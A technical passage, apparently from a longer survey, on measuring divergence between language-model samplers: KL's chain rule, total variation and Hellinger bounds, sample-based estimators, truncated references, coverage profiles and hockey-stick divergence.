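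## Adding up over tokens and estimating from samples

Cohen's attack works because small leaks accumulate over many answers. Divergence also accumulates within a single answer, over its tokens, and KL does so by plain addition. The log turns each sampler's product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Averaging the left side over the policy's outputs gives the KL of whole outputs. To average a term on the right, fix the prefix $y_{<t}$ and average over the next token, which gives the KL between the two next-token distributions, then average over the policy's prefixes. The result is KL's chain rule:

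$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it this way in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) state it for outputs of any length in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, counting the end-of-text marker as a token. The prefixes have to come from the policy, so averaging per-token KLs over a fixed file of human text does not give the KL between the two samplers.

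In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) think practitioners still default to KL largely because of the chain rule. Of the substitutes, only KL against a smoothed reference keeps this rule, because it is still a KL divergence.

### What replaces the chain rule

For TV there is an upper bound. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, wanted a training loss that works token by token, and proved that

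$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses a series of hybrid samplers in its proof, where hybrid $k$ draws its first $k$ tokens from the policy and the rest from the reference. Neighbouring hybrids differ in how they draw a single token, so the TV between them is the expected per-token TV at that step. By the triangle inequality, the TV between the policy and the reference over whole sequences is at most the sum of these per-token terms.

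In case 1, which compares the base model with a nucleus sampler, the per-token TV is 0.05. After 20 tokens the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible TV, and is no longer informative, while the true TV is 0.64.

When KL is finite, Li and colleagues get a tighter bound by adding the per-token KLs before applying Pinsker's inequality. If the per-token KL is at most 0.0001 nats over 4,096 tokens, this bounds the TV between the full sequence distributions at 0.45. Applying Pinsker to each token first gives a TV bound of 0.0071 per token, and these add up to 29, which is useless because TV cannot exceed 1. Adding KLs first doesn't help when the KL against a truncated reference is infinite.

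The overlap coefficient multiplies over independent steps. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) uses the simplest case, in which $m$ independent copies have an overlap of $\rho^m$. The order-½ Rényi divergence is a multiple of the overlap's logarithm, so it adds over independent steps, as does every other Rényi divergence.

Tokens are not independent, though. Write $\rho_{\le t}$ for the overlap between the two distributions of the first $t$ tokens, and $\rho(y_{<t})$ for the overlap between the next-token distributions at one prefix. Grouping the outputs by prefix gives

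$$\rho_{\le t}=\rho_{<t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim g}\big[\rho(y_{<t})\big],\qquad g(y_{<t})\propto\sqrt{\pi(y_{<t})\,q(y_{<t})}.$$

This is exact, but it averages over prefixes drawn from $g$, the geometric mean of the two samplers, rather than from the policy. A prefix that the reference cannot produce has zero weight, so what the policy generates after it does not affect the result.

Without access to $g$, we can still bound the total divergence by composition. If the order-½ divergence between next-token distributions lies between $a$ and $b$ bits at every prefix, then over $T$ tokens it lies between $Ta$ and $Tb$ bits. The same holds at any order. PMixED's privacy accounting uses this kind of bound, with a cap for each token and a total that grows with the number of tokens. In case 1 the kept mass never varies, so $a=b$ and the bound is exact. A real nucleus sampler might keep 0.95 of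 the mass at one prefix and nearly all of it at the next, which leaves a wide gap between $Ta$ and $Tb$.

Ideally, squared Hellinger distance would have a bound that averages over ordinary prefixes, as KL's chain rule does. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (2016) proves that $H^2$ between two distributions on the same Bayesian network is at most the sum of the $H^2$ values for each variable taken jointly with the variables it directly depends on. This bound is useful for sparse networks, but in a language model the last token depends on every earlier token, so its term is already $H^2$ for the entire output and the bound is trivial.

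Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proved a version that does apply to sequences, at the price of a logarithmic factor:

$$H^2(\pi,q)\le 100\,\log(T)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Their proof uses smoothing. At every step they mix a share λ of one distribution into the other, so that no probability ratio exceeds 1/λ. KL is then at most $H^2$ times a factor that grows with $\log(1/\lambda)$, so they can convert $H^2$ to KL, apply the chain rule, and convert back. They set λ proportional to $1/T$, which produces the $\log T$.

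*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) later replaced $100\log T$, which is 691 for 1,000 tokens, with the constant 7. The new proof relies on a "cut-and-paste" property, which *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) credits to Jayram. The overlap multiplies $\sqrt{\pi}$ by $\sqrt{q}$ at each step, so swapping the two at any step does not change it. The overlap between policy and reference therefore equals the overlap between a hybrid that alternates between them and a second hybrid that makes the opposite choice at each step.

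Even with a factor of 7, the bound is informative only if the per-token values sum to less than 1/7. If truncation is the only change to the model's distribution, meeting this condition over 1,000 tokens requires keeping more than about 99.97% of the probability mass per token on average.

### Why a per-token average is not a divergence between outputs

Averaging TV or $H^2$ over tokens keeps the reported value away from its maximum. But the average depends on how outputs are split into tokens and which distribution the prefixes come from, while a divergence between two distributions over outputs should depend only on the probabilities they give to each output.

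Suppose the policy writes the two-token outputs "Ax" and "Bx" with probability ½ each, while the reference writes "Ax" with probability 0.99 and "By" with probability 0.01. The TV of the first token is 0.49. The TV of the second token is 0 after A, because both samplers always write x, and 1 after B, because the policy always writes x and the reference always writes y. The expected TV of the second token is therefore 0.5 if the policy writes the first token and 0.01 if the reference does.

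| Measure | Whole outputs | Sum over tokens, policy's prefixes | Sum over tokens, reference's prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| $H^2$ | 0.296 | 0.726 | 0.236 |

The averages are half these sums. Neither average is symmetric, even though TV and $H^2$ are. Token order also matters. If both samplers wrote the same strings from right to left, the sum of TVs along the policy's prefixes would be 0.51 instead of 0.99, whereas KL's chain rule gives the same total in any order.

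In the last entry of the table, the sum over tokens (0.236) is smaller than the value for whole outputs (0.296), so the bound on $H^2$ needs a constant above 1.

The $H^2$ of whole outputs is still at least a quarter of the per-token average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows that the expected $H^2$ of one variable given another is at most four times the $H^2$ of the pair, and the bound follows from applying this to a prefix and its next token.

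A small per-token average shows little about how far apart two models are over long outputs. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) compared transformers trained to predict sequences of random binary outcomes. The paper calls TV over whole sequences "brutally strict", because it was high even between two models of the same process that differed only in their random seed. For one pair with different training processes, the estimate from 128 sequences was 1.0000.

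### Estimating from the policy's outputs

Nobody can sum over all possible outputs, so in practice an analyst draws outputs from the policy and computes the log probability of each under both samplers. Let $r(y)=q(y)/\pi(y)$, the reference's probability over the policy's. Each measure is then an average over the sample:

| Measure | Average of | Possible values of one term |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $-\log r$ | Any number, or infinity |
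| TV | $\max(0,\,1-r)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Overlap ρ | $\sqrt r$ | 0 upwards, with a mean square of at most 1 |

The TV row, for instance, holds because the policy's excess at an output is $\pi-q=\pi(1-r)$ wherever that is positive.

The mean log ratio is an unbiased estimate of KL when KL is finite, but it is noisy and can be negative. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each prefix of a sampled output, then add up these values rather than the log ratios of the sampled tokens. By the chain rule, this estimate is also unbiased. It cannot be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the mean log ratio. It needs no extra runs of the models, which already compute a probability for every token. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, where the KL was 6.76, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate fell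 from 0.16 to 0.11.

Exact per-token KLs are also better at detecting an infinite divergence than the mean log ratio, which stays finite until a sample contains an excluded token. An exact per-token KL is infinite as soon as a sample reaches a prefix where the policy gives an excluded token nonzero probability. For an untruncated policy and a nucleus sampler, this normally happens at the first token.

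Many reinforcement-learning libraries use a different estimator, $-\log r+(r-1)$, because it is never negative. The added term, $r-1$, averages zero only if the policy can produce everything the reference can, as Amini and colleagues note in passing. That condition fails when the policy is truncated and the reference is the base model, and the estimate can then be far too low. For a nucleus sampler with a kept mass of 0.95 at every token, $r$ is always 0.95. Then $-\log r$ is 0.0513 nats and $r-1$ is −0.05, so the formula, applied token by token, gives 0.0013 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the estimate is 1.9 bits, while the true divergence is 74 bits.

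**Total variation.** The terms lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most ¼, and 10,000 outputs give a standard error of at most 0.005, however long the outputs are. *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025) also points out that the variance is bounded, for models from physics. Estimating TV to within $e$ takes on the order of $1/e^2$ outputs, and so $n/e^2$ queries for outputs of $n$ tokens. Price and colleagues show that no method with the same access improves on this by more than a constant factor. If the models return only sampled tokens and no probabilities, the best method Price and colleagues give needs $n^2K/e^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the largest number of tokens that either sampler allows at a step.

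That accuracy is absolute, so it helps little when TV is near its maximum of 1. If all the overlap lay in 2% of the policy's outputs, 128 draws would miss it about 8% of the time, so an estimate of 1.0000 from 128 sequences is weak evidence against a true TV of 0.98.

Another problem is that noise in the probabilities pushes the estimate up. Suppose two identical models run on different software, and one reports each token's probability with an independent error of 1%. Over 1,000 tokens, the log ratio then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 nats, and the estimated TV is about 0.13 when it should be zero. Price and colleagues found this kind of noise in served models and reduced it by querying the same prefixes repeatedly. With enough repetitions, the estimated TV between two settings that ran the same underlying code fell to the noise floor, while the estimate for two settings that really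 differed levelled off above zero.

The variance of $\sqrt r$ is at most $1-\rho^2$, but the overlap $\rho$ may itself be tiny. Because the order-½ divergence is $D=-2\log_2\rho$, its accuracy depends on the error relative to $\rho$. In the worst case, getting even the order of magnitude of $\rho$ right takes about $1/\rho^2=2^D$ samples, and a relative error of 10% takes a hundred times as many.

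How hard the divergence is to estimate from samples depends on which sampler is narrower. If the policy is the base conditioned on an event of probability $2^{-20}$ and the reference is the base, the ratio $r$ of reference to policy probability is $2^{-20}$ for every output, so one sample gives the correct divergence of 20 bits. Best-of-1,024 is harder. Even if its probabilities were known, estimating its order-½ divergence of 8.00 bits to within 0.29 bits would take about 25,500 samples, while estimating its KL divergence to the same precision would take 25.

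Case 1 attains the worst case. The policy's output stays inside the nucleus throughout with probability $2^{-74}$, so in practice $r$ is zero for every sample. The estimated overlap is then zero and the estimated divergence is infinite, although the true value is 74 bits. The samples can give only a lower bound on $D$. If none of $N$ outputs lies in the reference's support, the policy's probability of that support is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Since ρ is at most the square root of that probability, $D$ is at least $\log_2(N/3)$, which is 11.7 bits for 10,000 outputs.

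Sampling from a different distribution can fix the estimate. In case 1, every sample drawn from the reference gives $\sqrt{\pi/q} = 0.95^{500}$, so the average is exact and corresponds to 74 bits. When each sampler excludes something the other allows, an analyst with both full next-token distributions can draw each token from their rescaled geometric mean and multiply the per-token overlaps $\rho(y_{<t})$. The average of that product is ρ, by the recursion above, but the product can still be noisy if the per-token overlaps vary a lot between texts.

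Smoothing mixes the base back into the reference, which removes the infinite terms by capping each sample's log ratio at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ plus its log ratio to the base. In case 1, with output mixing, practically every sample has the same log ratio, so a single draw is enough. Price and colleagues object that smoothing needs a hand-picked parameter and has no uniform guarantee of accuracy. This objection is fair if the goal is to approximate the original KL.

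Rare escapes still make the divergence hard to estimate, even with the cap. In case 3 at ε = 0.01, the forbidden string has a log ratio of 39.9 bits, while nearly all other samples have slightly negative ones, so measuring the divergence of 0.38 bits to within 0.04 takes about 10,000 samples.

### When the truncated probabilities are computable

All of these estimators assume that someone can compute $q(y)$. For a sampler that truncates and rescales at each step, this is easy. If every token of $y$ survives its mask,

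$$\log q(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log Z_t\big],$$

where $Z_t$ is again the kept mass. If any token falls outside its mask, $q(y)$ is zero. One pass of the base model over the text supplies everything, and this covers top-k, nucleus, min-p and greedy decoding, as well as a grammar mask that the decoder applies token by token.

It does not cover the base model conditioned on a property of the whole output, such as passing a filter, or satisfying a grammar without the distortion that step-by-step masking introduces. If $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs, the conditioned reference gives each output $y$ in $S$ probability $p(y)/p(S)$. The numerator is easy to compute, but $p(S)$ is a sum over every acceptable string.

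Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this difference for top-k and nucleus sampling in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. Their global version removes the same strings as the usual local one but rescales probabilities once, over whole strings, instead of at every token. The two versions can rank strings in opposite orders. The KL divergence between them can grow in proportion to the maximum string length, but it is at most log(1/m) per token, where m is the smallest probability mass kept at any step. For nucleus sampling at 0.95, this bound is 0.074 bits per token, or 38 bits over the 512 tokens generated in the paper's experiments. For top-10 sampling from a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, the kept mass is only guaranteed to be at least 10/50,432, so the bound is 12.3 bits per token.

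Since they could not compute $p(S)$, they sampled from the global version approximately with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes strings from the local sampler and accepts or rejects each one using only ratios of probabilities, so that the unknown constant cancels. (The global version mostly produced worse text, by a standard measure of similarity to human writing. They concluded that the distortion from step-by-step rescaling is part of what makes these decoders work.)

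The same cancellation rescues some comparisons between policies. For a policy whose outputs are all acceptable,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)-\log\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

The unknown term is the same for every such policy on a given prompt, so the difference between two policies' KLs is computable even when neither KL is. The order-½ divergence shifts by the same constant. TV does not, because the constant can't be separated from the rest of $\max(0,1-r)$, and with a smoothed reference it can't be separated from the rest of the logarithm. Both therefore require an estimate of $p(S)$, which an analyst can get by sampling from the base model and counting how many outputs are acceptable. This takes few samples if the filter passes one output in eight, but far more if it passes one in a billion.

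Sometimes the policy's probabilities are unavailable. Best-of-n multiplies an output's base probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and finding the rank $u$ requires scoring many other base outputs. When human writing takes the policy's place, its probabilities are unknown. Pimentel and colleagues observe that KL can still be estimated up to a constant that is the same for every generator, because the estimator needs only the generator's log probabilities of the human texts. KL with its arguments swapped, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, TV and the overlap all require the human probabilities. The usual workaround is to fit a second model to the human texts and use its probabilities instead, but a typical evaluation set of one to ten thousand sentences is too small to fit a good model.

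## How many base samples a divergence value stands for

Keeping one output in $2^k$ takes $k$ selection bits, so a number of bits corresponds to a number of draws. This suggests a practical test for any divergence. Suppose someone draws a batch of outputs from the reference $q$ and may return any one of them. The test is how large the batch must be for the returned output to follow the policy's distribution to within a TV of η. Block and Polyanskiy answered this for f-divergences, and the results for KL and its bounded substitutes are very different.

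### Picking one output from a batch

Picking from $n$ draws can multiply the probability of an event by at most $n$. The returned output can lie in an event $A$ only if one of the draws does, and the probability of that is at most $n\,q(A)$. So wherever the policy gives an output more than $n$ times its reference probability, the batch falls short by at least the difference. Adding up the shortfalls gives a lower limit on the error,

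$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ E_n(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_y\max\{0,\ \pi(y)-n\,q(y)\}.$$

The sum is the hockey-stick divergence, named after the graph of $\max(0,t-n)$, which is flat and then rises. At $n=1$ it is TV.

If the ratio of policy to reference probability, $\pi(y)/q(y)$, never exceeds $M$, rejection sampling can produce a sample from the policy using a batch of reference draws. It accepts each draw $y$ with probability $\pi(y)/(M\,q(y))$, and an accepted draw has exactly the policy's distribution. Each draw has a $1/M$ chance of acceptance, so the chance that all $n$ draws fail is at most $e^{-n/M}$, and $M\ln(1/\eta)$ draws are enough to keep that chance at or below $\eta$.

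When some ratios are enormous, Block and Polyanskiy put a cap $M$ on them. They discard the outputs above the cap and run rejection sampling on the rest. Discarding adds a TV error equal to the policy's probability of the discarded outputs, and a divergence can limit that probability if its function $f$ grows fast enough, because outputs with large ratios would push up the average of $f$. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of draws that suffices is

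$$n\approx(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{D_f(\pi\,\|\,q)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. For KL the slope is $\log t$, so a KL of $D$ nats needs about $e^{D/\eta}$ draws. For a Rényi divergence $D$ of order λ above one, the number is about $e^{D}\,\eta^{-1/(\lambda-1)}$. At order 2 the accuracy costs a factor of $1/\eta$, at order 1.1 it costs $\eta^{-10}$, and at infinite order the factor disappears.

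Block and Polyanskiy's theorem for KL has $4D/\eta$ in the exponent of the number of draws. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) reduces the number to $2^{(D+1.53)/\eta}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in bits, by using A\* sampling. This algorithm scores each draw by adding the log ratio to a random bonus that shrinks from one draw to the next, then returns the draw with the highest score. With an unlimited supply of draws, the selected draw has exactly the policy's distribution, and the base-2 log of its position in the sequence averages at most $D+1.53$. A batch of $n$ fails only if that position is beyond $n$, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most $(D+1.53)/\log_2 n$. Setting this bound equal to $\eta$ and solving for $n$ gives $2^{(D+1.53)/\eta}$.

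### How pessimistic the KL count is

Flamich and Wells also found the minimum average number of draws for any pair, if the sampler can decide as it goes when to stop. This minimum is the $M$ at which the hockey-stick divergence $E_M$ falls to η. The table compares it at η = 0.1 with the guarantees available from the KL divergence alone or the order-2 Rényi divergence alone.

| Policy and reference | Draws needed on average | Guarantee from KL | Guarantee from order 2 |
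|---|---|---|---|
| Event of probability $2^{-20}$, from the base | 940,000 | $2^{200}$ | 5.2 million |
| Best of 16, from the base | 9.6 | 93 million | 37 |
| Best of 1,024, from the base | 600 | $6\times10^{25}$ | 2,600 |
| Case 1, from the nucleus sampler | No number is enough | None | None |
| Case 3, from the truncated reference | 1 | None | None |

Case 3 needs only one draw because its TV of 0.01 is already within the allowed error. If the allowed error η were 0.005, about 5 billion draws from the untruncated base would be enough, but no number of draws from the truncated reference would be.

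The guarantees from KL look very loose for best-of-n, but nobody can improve them much without knowing more about the policy. Block and Polyanskiy prove this with a pair of two-outcome distributions. The policy produces some output with probability $2\eta$, and the reference produces it with probability $\eta/n$. A batch of $n$ reference samples then falls short by exactly $\eta$, although the KL is at most about $2\eta\log(2n)$ nats. Since that pair depends on the chosen $n$, they also construct a single pair that is nearly as bad for every large batch. These are worst cases over all pairs with a given divergence, and they are much more like case 3, with its rare jump to a nearly impossible output, than like best-of-n.

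A policy can have the same KL as best-of-16 and be far harder to imitate. One example is a policy that writes one fixed passage a fifth of the time and otherwise samples from the base. If the base probability of the passage is about 8 in a million, the KL is 2.65 bits, the same as for best-of-16. Imitating this policy to within 0.1 takes about 12,000 draws on average, compared with fewer than 10 for best-of-16. The reader therefore can't infer the number of draws from the KL without also knowing how the log ratios are spread.

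All these counts leave out the computation needed to find the ratios. For two language models with available log probabilities, this takes one pass of each model over each draw. Other settings can require much more computation. Flamich and Wells prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for one family of neural networks no algorithm can imitate every member to within 1/12 in time polynomial in the max-divergence.

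### Why bounded divergences lose the count

The sample-count formula inverts the slope of $f$. A divergence that stays finite when supports differ has a bounded slope, so the inverse does not exist for small enough η. Such a divergence has almost the same value whether a ratio is a million or infinite, so the bound that makes it usable against a truncated reference also removes the information that the count depends on.

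Block and Polyanskiy prove that no finite number of draws works in general. Their proof uses a truncated reference, though they do not describe it that way. They remove an event from a policy and rescale what remains to get the reference. No batch drawn from that reference contains the event, so the error is always at least the escaped mass. By choosing the event's probability, they can make any divergence with a bounded slope take any value up to its maximum.

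If the TV between the policy and the reference is at most $t$, a single draw from the reference already gives an accuracy of $t$, but no batch size gives better accuracy for every such pair. Hellinger distance and Rényi divergences of order below one have the same problem. With an order-½ divergence of $D$ bits, the escaped mass, meaning the policy's probability of outputs that the reference can never produce, can be as high as $1-2^{-D}$. At one bit, that is up to half of the policy's outputs.

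Bounded measures do, however, show when many draws are necessary. To reach accuracy η, a batch of $n$ needs $\sum_y\min\{\pi(y),\,n\,q(y)\}$ to be at least $1-\eta$. Each term is at most $n\min\{\pi,q\}$ and also at most $\sqrt{n\,\pi q}$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{1-\eta}{1-\mathrm{TV}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\ge(1-\eta)^2\,2^{D_{1/2}},$$

with $D_{1/2}$ in bits. For best-of-1,024 at η = 0.1, TV implies at least 117 draws and the order-½ divergence at least 208, while the true average is about 600. For the event of probability $2^{-20}$ the two limits are 940,000 and 850,000, so both are close to the truth. An analyst with a large order-½ divergence can safely say that imitating the policy takes a lot of sampling. A small one doesn't justify saying that it takes little.

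KL against a smoothed reference still corresponds to a number of samples, but they have to be drawn from the smoothed sampler. In case 1, with output mixing at ε = 0.01, the KL is 6.64 bits and one draw in 100 is untruncated. A batch of 230 contains at least one untruncated output 90% of the time, and those outputs are easy to spot because practically all of them contain a token outside the nucleus. The count does not apply to the nucleus sampler, where no batch is large enough, or to the base model, where one draw is enough.

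### The coverage profile

The scale that bounded divergences lose can be kept by recording how much probability lies above each ratio, without averaging the ratios at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\ge N\right].$$

Its value is always between 0 and 1. The name is slightly confusing, because a high value means the reference covers the policy poorly.

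KL is the mean of the log ratio, and the coverage profile gives the full distribution. If we plot coverage against $\log_2 N$ for $N$ above 1, the area under the curve exceeds KL by at most 0.53 bits, the most that outputs with ratios below 1 can subtract from the mean. When some mass escapes, the curve never reaches zero, so the area is infinite, but the height at every $N$ is still a probability.

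| Policy and reference | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = $10^6$ | N = $10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event of probability $2^{-20}$, from the base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best of 16, from the base | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 1,024, from the base | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, from the nucleus sampler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 3, from the truncated reference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
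| Case 3, from the base | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

When the reference is truncated, the coverage profile levels off at the escaped mass, which is the probability the policy places outside the reference's support. Any drop before that shows selection inside the support. Suppose a policy draws 90% of its outputs by running best-of-1,024 on the nucleus sampler of case 1 and the other 10% from the untruncated base. Its KL from the nucleus sampler is infinite, but its coverage is 0.90 at N = 100, 0.55 at N = 461, and 0.10 from N = 922 onwards. The drop shows the roughly ten bits of selection, and the final 0.10 is the tenth of the outputs outside the support.

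In case 3 the coverage is 0.01 at every $N$, because the forbidden string has an infinite ratio and everything else has a ratio just below 1. Measured from the base, the coverage stays at 0.01 up to $N = 10^{10}$, exactly the factor by which the policy raised the string's probability, and then drops to zero. None of the bounded divergences recovers that factor. In case 1 the coverage is 1 at every $N$, which shows that the policy is untruncated but hides any selection it may also have done. Detecting that selection requires a second profile measured from the base.

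KL limits coverage. Chen and colleagues use a lemma of Block and Polyanskiy to show that, for $N$ above $e$ and KL in nats,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

Chen and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible in the worst case. Case 3 is close to that worst case. Its KL from the base is 0.22 nats, so the bound at N = $10^{10}$ is 0.0100, almost exactly the true coverage. The bound is much looser for best-of-16, where it is 0.31 at N = 1,000 but the true coverage is zero.

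Bounded divergences also give upper bounds on coverage, but these bounds level off as $N$ grows. For TV the bound is $\mathrm{TV}/(1-1/N)$, since the reference can give the outputs in question at most $1/N$ of their policy probability. For Hellinger distance, Chen and colleagues derive $2H^2/(1-1/\sqrt N)^2$. As $N$ grows, the two bounds approach TV and $2H^2$. A small TV therefore guarantees that the profile's floor is low, but it doesn't determine the $N$ at which the profile falls.

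Another of their bounds sums the exact per-token KLs for each output of the policy and caps each total at $\log N$. The average of the capped totals, multiplied by $2/(\log N-1)$, is at least as large as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. The cap keeps this finite against any reference, but it is not an ideal substitute for KL. An untruncated policy measured against a nucleus sampler normally hits the cap at the first token of every output, and the bound is then above 1.

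### When KL is infinite or misleading in practice

Even without truncation, a reference can give some outputs zero probability. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the data consist of ones and zeros, ones are rare, and the model learns the frequency of ones in its training set. Here the data distribution acts as the policy and the trained model is the reference. If one example in 1,000 is a one and the training set has 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it contains no ones. The model then gives ones zero probability, and KL is infinite. With 10,000 training examples the chance is only 0.0045%, but the expected KL is still infinite, because any positive chance of infinity makes the average infinite. When the training set contains no ones, coverage is 0.001 at every $N$, which fairly reflects that the model misses one example in 1,000.

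Their experiments test whether coverage is also more useful than KL when both are finite. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers to find paths through layered graphs, and compared checkpoints by Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is right. The fine-tuning data mixed two classes of graph. In 90% of the problems, a parity rule determined which of four valid paths was correct, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the classes apart, but working it out was too hard for the model.

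KL fell throughout training. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model kept lowering its loss by fitting the larger class better and the smaller one worse. A model that keeps some probability on both answers will find the right one within a few attempts, but one that almost always follows the larger class's rule may need many. KL and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest KL gave a worse Pass@N than picking by tournament, which scores each checkpoint by its worst estimated coverage against the others.

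A second experiment varied path length by using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. A small share of the problems followed a rule that the model could not learn from the available data. After training, KL was proportional to path length, but coverage did not depend on it. This would be expected if the unlearnable problems account for most of the KL, since longer paths increase their log ratios without making the problems more common.

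Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out the difference, so the experiments do not show how often it matters in ordinary training. They also knew the data distribution exactly, which nobody does for human text. When the policy is itself a language model, its probabilities are known, and an analyst can estimate coverage from the log ratios already collected to estimate KL.

### Sampling takes fewer draws than estimating a constant

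Comparing a policy with a base model conditioned on some filter can require $p(S)$, the base probability that an output passes the filter. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) shows that estimating $p(S)$ takes more draws than sampling from the conditioned model.

They consider someone who draws from a reference and can compute the ratio of target to reference only up to an unknown constant. For a filter, the ratio is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, and the constant is $p(S)$. Their results use the coverage profile and its running total, the integrated coverage

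$$\mathrm{ICov}_M(\pi\,\|\,q)=\int_0^M\mathrm{Cov}_t(\pi\,\|\,q)\,dt.$$

Up to constant factors:

- Sampling to within a TV of η takes $M\log(1/\eta)$ draws, where $M$ is a level at which $\mathrm{Cov}_M\le\eta$.
- Estimating the constant to within a factor of $1\pm\eta$ takes $M/\eta$ draws, where $M$ is a level at which $\mathrm{ICov}_M/M\le\eta$.

Sampling thus depends on the profile at a single level, while estimation depends on the profile at every level up to $M$. Coverage never rises with $N$, so its average up to $M$ is at least its value at $M$, and estimation therefore needs an $M$ at least as large as sampling does.

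If a filter passes one output in eight, 18 draws are enough to sample from the conditioned model at η = 0.1, because they include at least one passing output more than 90% of the time. Estimating the pass rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 700 draws. If the filter passes one output in $2^{20}$, sampling takes 2.4 million draws and estimating the pass rate takes 105 million.

When the reference is truncated, $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ and $\mathrm{ICov}_M/M$ are both at least the escaped mass, so if η is smaller than the escaped mass, no $M$ satisfies the condition for either task. Block and Shetty prove a matching negative result for divergences with a bounded slope, such as TV and Hellinger distance. If only the value of such a divergence is known, no finite number of draws guarantees an accurate estimate.

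### Max-divergence after discarding a small mass

The hockey-stick divergence and the coverage profile are close relatives. In a footnote, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the relation as

$$E_N(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)-N\,q\!\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\ge N\right).$$

Coverage counts the full probability of every output whose ratio reaches $N$, while the hockey-stick divergence counts only the part above $N$ times the reference probability. For best-of-16 at $N = 8$, coverage is 0.52 and the hockey-stick divergence is 0.16. An output with a ratio of at least $2N$ has at least half its probability above $N$ times the reference probability, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}\le2E_N$. Both measures count outputs that the reference can't produce in full, so both level off at the escaped mass as $N$ grows.

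*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls the hockey-stick divergence perhaps the most natural way to measure the error of approximate rejection sampling. Sriraman and Block use it to describe how good a reference is for best-of-n. They point out that theories that assume a fixed upper bound on the ratio are unrealistic for long outputs, except when the reward only marks an output as right or wrong.

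The same quantity is central to differential privacy, as Block and Polyanskiy mention. Approximate differential privacy takes the guarantee of a $k$-bit max-divergence budget, as in copy protection, and relaxes it by a small allowance δ. For every event $A$,

$$\pi(A)\le2^k\,q(A)+\delta.$$

This inequality is hardest to satisfy on the set of outputs with ratios above $2^k$, so the guarantee holds exactly when $E_{2^k}(\pi\,\|\,q)\le\delta$. By Flamich and Wells's result on capped ratios, the smallest $k$ that works is the smallest max-divergence, in bits, of any policy within a TV of δ from $\pi$.

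The allowance makes little difference for ordinary selection. With δ = 0.1, the max-divergence of best-of-16 falls from 4 bits to 3.3, and that of best-of-1,024 from 10 to 9.2. With a truncated reference, however, the smoothed max-divergence is finite only if δ is at least the escaped mass. In case 1, δ would have to be practically 1, which would exclude practically all of the policy's probability mass from the measurement.

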